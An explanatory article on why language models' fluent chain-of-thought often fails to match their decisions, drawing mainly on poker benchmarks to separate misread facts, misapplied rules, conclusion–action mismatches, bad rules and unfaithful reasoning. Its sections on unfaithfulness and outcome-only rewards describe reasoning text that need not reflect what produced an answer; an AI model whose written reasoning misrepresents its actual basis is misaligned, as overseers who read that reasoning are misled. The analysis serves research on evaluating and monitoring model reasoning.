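# Gaps between fluent chain-of-thought reasoning and correct decisions in language models

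## How a language model writes reasoning and then chooses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the leading ones now write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is sometimes a poor guide to the answer, although readers naturally take it as the answer's basis. A model can analyse a poker hand in professional vocabulary and then make a losing bet, or state a rule correctly and then reach a conclusion that breaks it. Researchers have measured these failures mostly in games, where a computer can work out a good move to compare with the model's. The failures are less strange given that the same mechanism produces both the reasoning and the answer, and no separate part checks one against the other.

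### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or a comma. It takes in all the tokens so far, runs one fixed round of calculation (a forward pass) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so writing a paragraph of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

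Each pass can do only a limited amount of work because it goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), the tokens so far fully determine what the next pass can compute. Models do cache intermediate results, but only to save time, because they could recompute everything in the cache from the text.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Writing it helps because the text becomes input to every later pass. A model that must multiply two long numbers in a single pass will probably fail, but if it first writes the partial products, later passes need only add them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the general version of this argument for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Writing T tokens sends the information through T passes in sequence, and with enough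 intermediate tokens a transformer can solve problems that no single pass can. The paper also reports a test of small transformers on a family of algebra problems that require many dependent steps. With a chain, the models reached perfect accuracy at every input length, and erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance. The theory does not require the chain to be readable by people or to describe the computation accurately.

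A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they injected the concept "green", the line ended in "green". A decision could in principle also form before the model writes the reasoning that leads up to it, and that reasoning would still read like an argument for the decision.

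### The action is more text

When a model plays a game, its action is the move it submits in writing. The poker software in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) scans the output for one of five words (fold, check, call, raise, all-in) and for a valid amount where the move needs one. An invalid output triggers a retry, and repeated failures count as a fold. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates the stated conclusion from the action more clearly. Under one set of instructions, the model reasons step by step, then writes a line labelled DECISION and a short machine-readable record containing the move. The labelled line holds the model's stated conclusion about which move to make, and the record holds the action. Nothing forces the move in the record to match the labelled line, or either one to follow from the reasoning.

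An ordinary poker program contains an instruction that compares two numbers and always makes it call if the comparison favours calling. A language model has no such instruction. Suppose it has just written that its chance of winning is high enough to justify a call. Those words become part of the input for the next token and make "call" more probable, because similar words usually came before that conclusion in the training data. This is a learned tendency, often a very strong one, but other features of the text also affect the probability of "call", such as an earlier remark that the hand looks marginal, the number of opponents still in, and the hand's resemblance to ones that players in the training data usually folded.

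The chain of thought has no special standing among these influences. Experimenters can stop a model, edit its reasoning and restart it, and *Unreliable narrators* (Amii, 2026) notes that the restarted model cannot tell the edited version from its own. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about exclamations. When a model writes "aha", the only change for the next pass is one extra token of input. The paper concludes that people should stop calling such text thought. That claim is stronger than the mechanism alone supports, since a token that carries a correct partial result can help later passes. Experiments are needed to test whether the written reasoning drives the choice, a property researchers call faithfulness. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sums up the findings so far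 by saying that the text "isn't necessarily faithful".

### From a prompting trick to reasoning models

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before a question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution spells out that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), achieved the best result at the time on a standard collection of school word problems.

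In that work, the benefit disappeared when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, as one would expect, since later text cannot influence earlier tokens. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models of that generation wrote chains that were "fluent but illogical" and scored worse than they did without them.

From 2024, developers trained language models to write a long reasoning trace before answering. A reasoning trace is the full text of the reasoning for one answer or one move. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first of these reasoning models. Developers train them mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics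 exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

### What the reward pays for

OpenAI did not publish its method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model of the kind, R1-Zero, worked on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It earned a reward with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

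The arithmetic shows what follows from this. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training method gave every attempt a score relative to the group, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 get the right answer, with right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so one that reaches the right answer by luck after an invalid step is reinforced as much as a valid derivation. Likewise, an attempt with nine sound steps followed by an error is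 penalized as much as one that makes no sense.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, call this an outcome-based reward and describe this type of training as a standard part of finishing a language model. It raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. It should arguably also improve the reasoning indirectly, since bad steps tend to produce wrong answers, which lose reward. That argument holds only as far as the answer depends on the steps, and it is weaker where errors can cancel out or a good guess is enough. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to correct answers on school problems and found that only two had got there by coincidence. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were much more common on olympiad problems among models trained on outcomes, including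 DeepSeek-R1, with 80.1% of the answers correct but only 39.7% of the reasoning.

Developers have also tried rewarding the reasoning steps, using process reward models, which are separate models that score a chain piece by piece. Kambhampati and colleagues note that these have "taken a back seat" since R1 appeared. DeepSeek said it avoided such scorers in R1-Zero because the model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes in long training runs, and retraining the scorer takes a lot of computing. The released version of R1 added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which makes it easier to read but no sounder.

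Training can also reward the reasoning itself, at least where a second model can learn to recognise a valid argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning" and train a model to write proofs, while a second model scores each whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1 for rigour. Part of the reward is for the first model's assessment of its own proof, so that admitting a flaw earns more reward than denying it. The trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate mathematics competition.

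### Why researchers test with games

Showing that a decision was wrong requires knowing what a right one would have been. Nobody can know this for certain in a negotiation or a business plan, which is why Wang uses card games instead. In a game, the experimenter knows the whole state, including cards the player cannot see. The rules are exact and the legal moves are few enough to list. A computer can also supply a reference action, a move to compare with the model's. In chess, this usually comes from an engine, a program that searches ahead and scores each legal move. In poker, it comes from a solver, which calculates a strategy, or from a fixed rule.

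Researchers can also use the same setting to check the facts inside the reasoning. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a second language model compares each reasoning trace with the true winning chances, calculated by an external tool, and flags errors such as calling a pair of aces a weak hand. It is instructed not to deduct points for differences in strategy alone.

A reference action also removes luck from the measurement. A poker player can easily lose a hand after a good call or win one after a foolish call, so chips won over a few hundred hands are a poor measure of decision quality. Wang's simulator logs a reference action beside every decision and compares the two, regardless of who wins the hand.

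### Equity, pot odds and equilibrium play

Most of the poker experiments use Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the table. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). The basic decision rests on two numbers. Equity is a hand's expected share of the pot if no more betting took place. Pot odds are the cost of a call divided by the size of the pot after the call:

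pot odds = call / (pot + call)

Say the pot is 50 chips and a call costs 10. Calling would bring the pot to 60, so the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. If the hand's equity is 0.42, calling gains 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average, which is better than folding, which gains nothing. At an equity of 0.10, calling loses 4 chips on average. Calling breaks even when equity equals the pot odds, so if no further betting is to come, the player can choose between calling and folding by comparing the two numbers.

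Wang derives the reference action from this comparison. A program estimates the equity by dealing out the unknown cards at random 500 times, which leaves a typical sampling error of about two percentage points for a hand like the one above. Under a fixed rule, the reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is above them by less than 0.05, and raise otherwise. Here the equity is 0.42 and the pot odds are 0.167, so the reference action is to raise. However, the comparison shows only that calling is better than folding. Whether raising would earn more than calling depends on how the opponents respond, which neither number measures.

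A full answer would account for how opponents respond. Equilibrium play, which poker players often call game-theoretically optimal (GTO), is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang uses the simpler rule because computing an exact equilibrium for several players is intractable at this scale. A decision that conflicts with the rule is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than one that conflicts with a good solver. But if the model has written down the rule and both numbers, one can check whether its conclusion follows from them without assuming that the rule leads to good play.

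## Five ways an analysis and a decision can come apart

Checking whether a model's conclusion follows from its own stated rule and numbers catches only one kind of failure. The numbers may be wrong, the rule may be a bad one, or the model may reach one conclusion and then submit a different move. The text may also be correct throughout, even though the model would have made the same move without it. These failures need different tests and probably different remedies.

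### One hand, five failures

Take an invented poker hand. All five shared cards are on the table and the pot holds 90 chips. The model has 30 chips left and needs all of them to call, so it can only call or fold, and no betting can follow. The pot odds are 30/120, or 0.25. The model holds a pair of nines, which beats 40% of the hands that this opponent would bet here, so its equity is 0.40. Calling gains 0.40 × 120 − 30 = 18 chips on average, so the right action is to call. Each of the five failures can occur here without the others:

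1. The model misreads the facts. It overlooks its pair and puts its equity at 0.10. It correctly infers from this number that it should fold, and it folds.
2. Its conclusion does not follow from its stated premises. It writes that its equity is 0.40, that the pot odds are 0.25 and that it should call whenever equity is higher. It then concludes that it should fold, and it folds. This is a misapplied rule.
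3. Its action differs from its stated conclusion. The reasoning is right from start to finish and ends with "call", but the model submits a fold.
4. The reasoning is consistent but the decision is wrong. The model has both numbers right, but its rule is to call only with at least an even chance of winning. Under that rule it should fold, and it does.
5. The text is not what produced the decision. The model writes a perfect analysis and calls, but it would have called whatever the analysis said. This is unfaithfulness.

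The first four cases look the same to someone who sees only the fold, and the fifth looks fine to someone who reads only the trace. The first four can occur even when the text drove the decision. For example, a model that misread its hand might well have called if it had written 0.40 instead of 0.10. The text may also have influenced the decision when the action contradicts the conclusion. The reasoning may have raised the probability of "call" to 97%, and the software that picks the tokens may have drawn "fold" from the remaining 3%.

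Earlier researchers categorized these failures differently. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023), Liu, Sanyal and colleagues asked models what a pronoun refers to in short sentences, such as one in which a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". One model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. That conclusion contradicts its premises, but the researchers also counted wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer as self-contradiction, though it need not contain any contradiction. On 50 such sentences, without worked examples, they found self-contradiction in 28% of GPT-3.5's responses and 10% of Claude 3 Opus's. In those runs the models gave the answer first, so the reasoning could not have produced it.

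Outside games, models sometimes notice something in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%), the model identified the fault in its reasoning but not in its final answer. This is closest to a mismatch between conclusion and action, but it fits that description exactly only when the model had also concluded that it should tell the user about the fault.

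Reading a chain of thought is not enough to show that it is unfaithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts two definitions of faithful reasoning. The first requires only that each step match the correct chain, so an explanation invented after the fact can meet it. The stricter one depends on what happens when an experimenter changes a step. In the hand above, the experimenter would replace 0.40 with 0.10 and let the model continue. If the decision depends on the text, the model should now fold, and if it depends only on the original question, the model will still call. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a chain as necessary when disturbing it changes the answer.

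In a related test, the model has to answer before it finishes reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice examples in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the model gave the same answer before reasoning and after every step. This suggests that the reasoning was often unnecessary, but it does not prove that the reasoning had no influence, because different reasoning might have changed the answer.

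### Sound reasoning and right actions

Reasoning counts as sound here if its facts are true and its conclusion follows from them under the rule it states. Logicians would also require the rule to be true, but then a bad rule that the model follows correctly would be indistinguishable from a blunder in the facts. Crossing sound and unsound reasoning with right and wrong actions gives four combinations:

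| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The model analyses the situation well and plays accordingly | The model submits a different move from the one it concluded, or follows a bad rule |
| **Unsound reasoning** | Errors cancel out, or do not affect the choice | A misread fact or a misapplied rule leads to a mistake |

Unfaithful text can appear in any of the four cells, because the table describes what the text contains, not what it caused. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar table with faithfulness in place of soundness. Two experts labelled 1,183 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong ones. However, the experts could judge only from the text, and about 58% of their unfaithful labels went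 to chains with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Those flaws are evidence of unsound reasoning more than of what produced the answer.

The table can't be filled in from a model's win rate, partly because of luck. *PokerSkill* (2026) notes that the result of one hand can vary by hundreds of big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), so raw win rates are unreliable without tens of thousands of hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), language models each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that plays close to equilibrium. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting won 29.05 big blinds per hundred hands, which looks superb because strong professionals win about 5 against their usual opponents.

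The benchmark then corrects for luck in steps. Averaging each result over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI might have held reduces GPT-5.4's figure to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for favourable random choices by the opponent leaves −17.84. The model was losing heavily, even though its raw results over 5,000 hands were positive.

Even a perfect correction for luck would measure only the average quality of the actions, so it would provide no information about the rows of the table. That average also combines many skills into one number. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 of 50 sessions, but ranked fifth of seven models on the average of nine skill scores.

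Filling in the rows requires checking the reasoning itself. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts et al., 2025) divides each decision into two or three questions whose answers a program can compute. In Surround, a game in which each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash, the model must report what is in the neighbouring squares, list the possible moves and say whether each leads to at least ten free squares. GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on such questions across eight games. The method catches misread facts well, but a model could answer every question correctly and still choose a move that does not follow from its answers.

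### Hard cases

In one hand that Provost and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 held the king of hearts and the jack of spades. It described them as a "strong suited broadway hand", meaning two high cards of the same suit, and raised. The suits were different, but king-jack is normally strong enough to raise in that position anyway, so the action was probably right. This hand belongs in the cell for unsound reasoning and right action. The same misreading could lead to a wrong action in a hand where the suits matter.

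Equilibrium play can require a player to choose at random, which complicates the idea of a right action. Consider a poker game with only a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put in 1 chip and receive one card, and the higher card wins. Suppose the first player bets 1 chip and the second holds the queen. The pot is now 3 chips and a call costs 1, so the pot odds are 1/4. In equilibrium the first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so the queen is ahead one time in four. Calling and folding therefore earn the same on average, but the second player must call at random a third of the time, because the first could profit by bluffing more with the jack against someone who always folds, or by never bluffing against someone who always calls.

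Neither a single call nor a single fold with the queen is an error, so a reference that listed only the more common action, folding, would wrongly mark every call as a mistake. Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes, in which a player loses value by taking an action that equilibrium play never uses, from frequency mistakes, in which a player uses acceptable actions in the wrong proportions. Only a record of many similar hands can reveal a frequency mistake. Their benchmark does not score frequency mistakes because its opponent does not adapt to exploit them, but they found that the language models randomised much less than GTO Wizard AI.

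A bluff can look like a contradiction between analysis and action, because the model bets with a hand that it has just described as weak. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the model writes that its hand cannot win if the opponent calls, but that a bet of 50 will make the opponent fold half the time. Betting gains 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 chips on average. If the estimate is reasonable and the model bets, its decision is consistent with its analysis. A reference rule based only on equity would wrongly count the bet as an error. If the trace had instead described the hand as strong, the model would have misread the facts, even though the bet was the same.

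A hedge that overrides a crude rule is harder to judge. In Wang's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule, which requires a raise at those numbers. But it then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". The call may have been good poker, but it contradicts the rule as the model stated it, and its reason adds no information because an equity estimate already accounts for the hand's strength and the number of opponents.

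The case is different if the trace includes a reason that the rule's inputs do not cover, such as the fact that the rule ignores the players still to act, one of whom has been raising constantly. A cautious call can follow from that reason. This seems to me the natural place to draw the line, but counts of misapplied rules will depend somewhat on how strictly researchers read such remarks.

Finally, a model may write "fold", notice an error and end with "call". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that philosophers disagree about whether attitudes held at different times can be incoherent with each other. A workable rule for reasoning traces is to compare only the statements the model has not withdrawn. If the model corrects its equity estimate and changes its conclusion to match, the trace is consistent. If it writes that 0.40 is above 0.25,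 concludes that it should call, and then adds "wait, fold", it has withdrawn the conclusion but kept the premises, so the new conclusion does not follow.

Models change their minds less often than the many second thoughts in a typical trace suggest. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reflections that eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) looked for changes of strategy in over a million traces from small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. These changes appeared in about 6.3% of traces and generally did not improve accuracy.

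### Contradiction and error

A misapplied rule and a mismatch between conclusion and action are both self-contradictions, so a reader can detect them without knowing the right move or even the cards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people with the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. People with opposite views on taxation can agree that these beliefs are inconsistent. A reader can compare a language model's sentences with each other and with its move without settling whether the model has beliefs.

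Detecting the remaining failures requires information from outside the text. A misread fact requires the actual cards, a bad rule requires a better rule or a solver, and unfaithfulness requires an experiment on the model. In a negotiation, an observer with just the transcript may be able to establish only the two kinds of self-contradiction with much confidence.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what. If a model writes that its equity is 0.40 and the pot odds are 0.25, and then folds, either the fold or the estimate may be the mistake. If the true equity was 0.10, folding was right. Some inconsistency is even reasonable. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book must contain an error somewhere. A model that makes twenty estimates and warns that at least one is probably wrong is inconsistent in the same harmless way.

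Contradictions are also hard to spot in ordinary prose. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find them, it had an F1 score of 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for people. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Models can also contradict themselves across separate answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines models that define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that they didn't.

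The formal definition of potemkin understanding depends on how people misunderstand concepts. Let f be a function that labels each possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct labelling. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its f ≠ f*. The main experiment used a definition as the keystone, on the assumption that a person who can define a haiku knows what a haiku is.

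The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example, 40% at editing one, and about 27% at judging whether an example fitted the concept. The researchers call this failure rate the "potemkin rate", and they report it as 0.55 for the judging task because they double the error rate there so that 1 means guessing.

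Finding those failures required an answer key, but another test checked only whether models contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then had to identify which it was in a separate query. The overall score was 0.22 on the same doubled scale, so the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored only 0.03.

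The claim that people would not fail in this way rests on examples, as the researchers did not measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. The experiment tested defining a concept and using it as separate tasks, so the models' failures are not quite the same as misapplying a rule within one trace. But they make a correctly stated rule weaker evidence that the model will apply it correctly.

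## Poker: expert vocabulary built on wrong facts

*PokerSkill* notes that language models can fluently explain pot odds and ranges (a range is the set of hands a player could hold in a given situation), yet lose heavily when they play. People who read the models' reasoning traces found that many bad decisions start from a wrong fact, such as a misread card, which the model then analyses in professional vocabulary. The best models tested in 2026 misread their cards much less often, and most of their remaining losses probably come from poor strategy.

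### Eight models against poker programs

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in two simplified forms of poker. Leduc Hold'em uses six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player receives one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. Limit Texas Hold'em is ordinary Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

The models played against four programs in each game. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) learns by playing against itself and averaging its past strategies. Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a general learning method first used on Atari video games, and Deep Monte Carlo (DMC) comes from work on the Chinese card game DouDizhu. CFR+ gets close to equilibrium play by repeatedly going through the game and shifting towards the actions that would have earned more. It needs too much computation for Limit Hold'em, so the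 researchers used Deep CFR for that game, which approximates the same calculation with a neural network.

Each pairing lasted 100 games. The players played 50 deals, then swapped seats and played the same 50 again, which removes some of the luck because each side gets the other's cards. In Leduc, GPT-4.1 mini won 14.0 chips on average across the four opponents and GPT-4o won 9.0, while the other six models lost. In Limit Hold'em all eight lost on average, from 42.2 chips for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to 205.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. (The paper's discussion credits GPT-4o with some gains that its results table lists under GPT-4.1 mini.)

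Individual results in the table are unreliable. In Limit Hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from DQN and lost 105 to NFSP, but one game can be worth up to 99 chips, so a couple of big pots could account for either number. The results against the equilibrium programs are more convincing because all eight models lost to CFR+ in Leduc and to Deep CFR in Limit Hold'em.

### Three flaws in the traces

To explain these losses, the researchers read the reasoning traces and described three recurring flaws. One is mostly a matter of following a bad rule. The models rely on shallow heuristics, such as "I have a face card" or a feeling that the opponent is probably bluffing, where a professional would compare equity with pot odds.

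*PokerSkill* offers a hypothesis for why models don't use the better rules they know. Several principles usually apply to a hand at once, and the model has to pick the one that should decide the action. The shared cards may favour one action, the pot odds another and the opponent's earlier bets a third. For example, an ace with no pair is good enough to call with after some betting sequences and worthless after others. The paper calls this the decision-binding problem.

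Another flaw is misreading the facts. GPT-4o held a king and a ten of different suits in Limit Hold'em, with 3 chips in the pot and 1 chip to call. It wrote that the hand was "not strong enough to profitably continue". An equity calculator gives the hand about 60% equity. With no further betting, a call would need only 25% equity to break even, and would gain 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 chips on average. Later betting complicates this estimate, but the hand is clearly better than GPT-4o described.

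The third flaw is the knowing–doing gap, in which a model states the right choice and then takes another. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* gives the example of Qwen2.5-3B, which it describes as holding a ten and a three, reasoning that folding was best, and then raising. However, the trace in the appendix does not match this description. There the model holds the ten of hearts and the two of clubs and wrongly calls them a "suited connector", which means two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks. It then calls the hand decent, concludes that a raise is optimal, and raises. The raise follows from the model's reasoning, but that reasoning relies on a false description of the cards.

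GPT-4o's trace with the king and ten is a better example of a mismatch, although the paper presents it as a case of heuristics and misreading. The trace includes arguments that the hand is too weak to play and that folding "preserves chips for stronger hands", but it concludes that the optimal decision is "to call and see the flop" (the first three shared cards). The model then folds. The fold agrees with the arguments but contradicts the conclusion, so it would be hard to say whether the conclusion or the fold better reflects the model's knowledge.

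The prompts in both examples also wrongly state that each player receives exactly one private card, then list two. This mistake probably doesn't explain why the model called a ten and a two a suited connector, but it is an awkward flaw in a test of factual accuracy.

### Scoring the flaws

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini score 20 traces from each of five models. It gave each trace 0, 1 or 2 for reasoning from principles instead of heuristics, for factual accuracy, and for consistency between reasoning and action. These are the average scores in Limit Hold'em, next to each model's average result against the four programs:

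| Model | Chips | Principles | Facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −205.8 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −121.6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −44.6 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −46.7 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | −42.2 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

Every model scored highest on consistency. Even Qwen2.5-3B, which made major factual errors in most of its traces, usually did what its reasoning recommended. The larger Qwen2.5 models improved most on facts. Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as Qwen2.5-7B on principles but far better on facts, and it lost about a third as many chips. The two models surely differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that greater factual accuracy reduced the losses.

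Reasoning more like a professional did not clearly improve results. In Limit Hold'em, o4-mini scored much higher on principles than GPT-4.1 mini but lost about as much. In Leduc, the difference in principles was even larger (1.80 against 0.98), yet o4-mini lost 2.6 chips on average while GPT-4.1 mini won 14.0. A hundred games per opponent are too few to establish that GPT-4.1 mini was the better player, but the results give no sign that o4-mini's more expert language helped. When the researchers trained a small model on expert-style traces, its score for principles also rose much more than its score for facts.

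These scores are rough. With 20 traces, one complete contradiction lowers a model's consistency by 0.1, so o4-mini's 1.88 could reflect a single bad trace and a minor lapse. Under its instructions, the judge assesses whether the reasoning implies the action, so a low score can mean either a misapplied rule or an action that differs from the stated conclusion. GPT-4.1 mini also scored its own traces.

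To check the judge, the researchers had it score 20 professional-style traces, and it gave them all full marks. GPT-5 had helped to produce those traces, so the result shows that the judge gives high scores to polished expert reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the judge can detect errors in reasoning that only sounds expert, which is harder. However, the researchers had first refined the judge's instructions on a small set of good, medium and poor traces they had scored by hand.

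### PokerBattle.ai

In autumn 2025, nine models played one another for five days in PokerBattle.ai, an online no-limit poker game in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The organisers logged the reasoning behind every decision. Van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that each model began with $100,000 of play money and sat down with $2,000 at a time, and that four tables ran in parallel. The blinds were $10 and $20. OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with $33,641 and Grok third with $28,796, after 3,799 hands each. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000.

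Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model lab, analysed the traces. According to van der Hoeven's summary, she found that the best models played well before the flop, where players mostly choose from well-known lists of hands. o3, Claude and Grok chose sensible bet sizes for their seats and adjusted to their opponents, much as regular online players do.

Play got worse once shared cards appeared. Some models got their own hand, the shared cards or the betting wrong, then used these errors to justify aggressive bets. They also thought mainly about the two cards they held. A strong player considers what to do with every hand they could have in that situation, because an opponent can only guess which one they hold.

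According to Livschitz, the models rarely bluffed on purpose, and many of their apparent bluffs came from misread hands or wrong ideas about equity. Someone who saw only the moves, without the reasoning traces, might have mistaken these for daring plays. The models also often called because they assumed their opponents were bluffing, which loses money at a table where few players bluff deliberately.

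In one very large pot, o3 held two aces and Gemini 2.5 Pro held two queens. Gemini wrote in its trace that it was often behind, but it still put in 500 big blinds. Pot odds can justify calling with a hand that is often behind, but Gemini had oversimplified o3's range and counted too many bluffs in it, which made a poor call look reasonable.

The models also changed their play a great deal based on a few hands, yet made surprisingly little use of the cards opponents revealed at the end of a hand, which are the best evidence of how someone plays. Van der Hoeven's summary describes these kinds of errors but does not report how often each model made them.

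### A hand dealt by o3

In Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, the statistician and poker player Nate Silver describes a smaller test he ran in 2025. He asked o3 to simulate a hand with eight players, draw the cards at random and narrate the action. One player, a mathematics professor named Grace, had an ace and a two of different suits. Three opponents had already shown strength by raising, but she called $625 more, "liking the direct odds". Silver says the odds were terrible and that a solver would continue in her position with a pair of aces and a few bluffs.

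The shared cards were two queens, two fours and a five. Grace made a small bet after the last card, and Kat called with a pair of nines and Rob with an ace and a king. Kat had the best hand, because queens and nines beat queens and fours, but o3 split the pot between Grace and Rob. It also reported that Kat had lost $650, although she had put in $1,150.

Silver called o3's explanations "word salad" that might sound smart to someone who doesn't know poker. One explanation was that Rob just called because raising "serves no purpose", but a raise might have made better hands fold.

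A single simulated hand is weak evidence of how o3 plays, especially as bad calls could be part of the story. But o3 also awarded the pot to the wrong players. When Silver asked it separately whether the nines or the ace and two would win with those shared cards, it answered correctly. It seems that o3 could apply the rule in isolation but not while it was also inventing characters, tracking bets and choosing moves. Silver then had Deep Research, a slower ChatGPT mode that uses more computing power, simulate eight hands. It did better, but it got chip counts wrong and said one player could make a flush when the cards did not allow it.

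### Why chip totals say so little

o3's profit at PokerBattle.ai was about 1,835 big blinds, or 48 per hundred hands. That is nearly ten times what a strong professional usually wins. Most of this success reflects the opposition, since Llama 4 alone supplied 5,000 big blinds to the rest of the table.

Luck makes the order of the leading players almost meaningless. If a player's result over a hundred hands has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, which is plausible for this kind of poker, then the total over 3,799 hands has a standard deviation of 100 × √38, or about 616 big blinds (roughly $12,300). Only $7,895 separated first place from third. o3's profit is about three standard deviations above zero, so it was probably better than the average player at that table. But it would take about 160,000 hands to distinguish a professional's win rate of 5 big blinds per hundred hands from zero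 by two standard errors.

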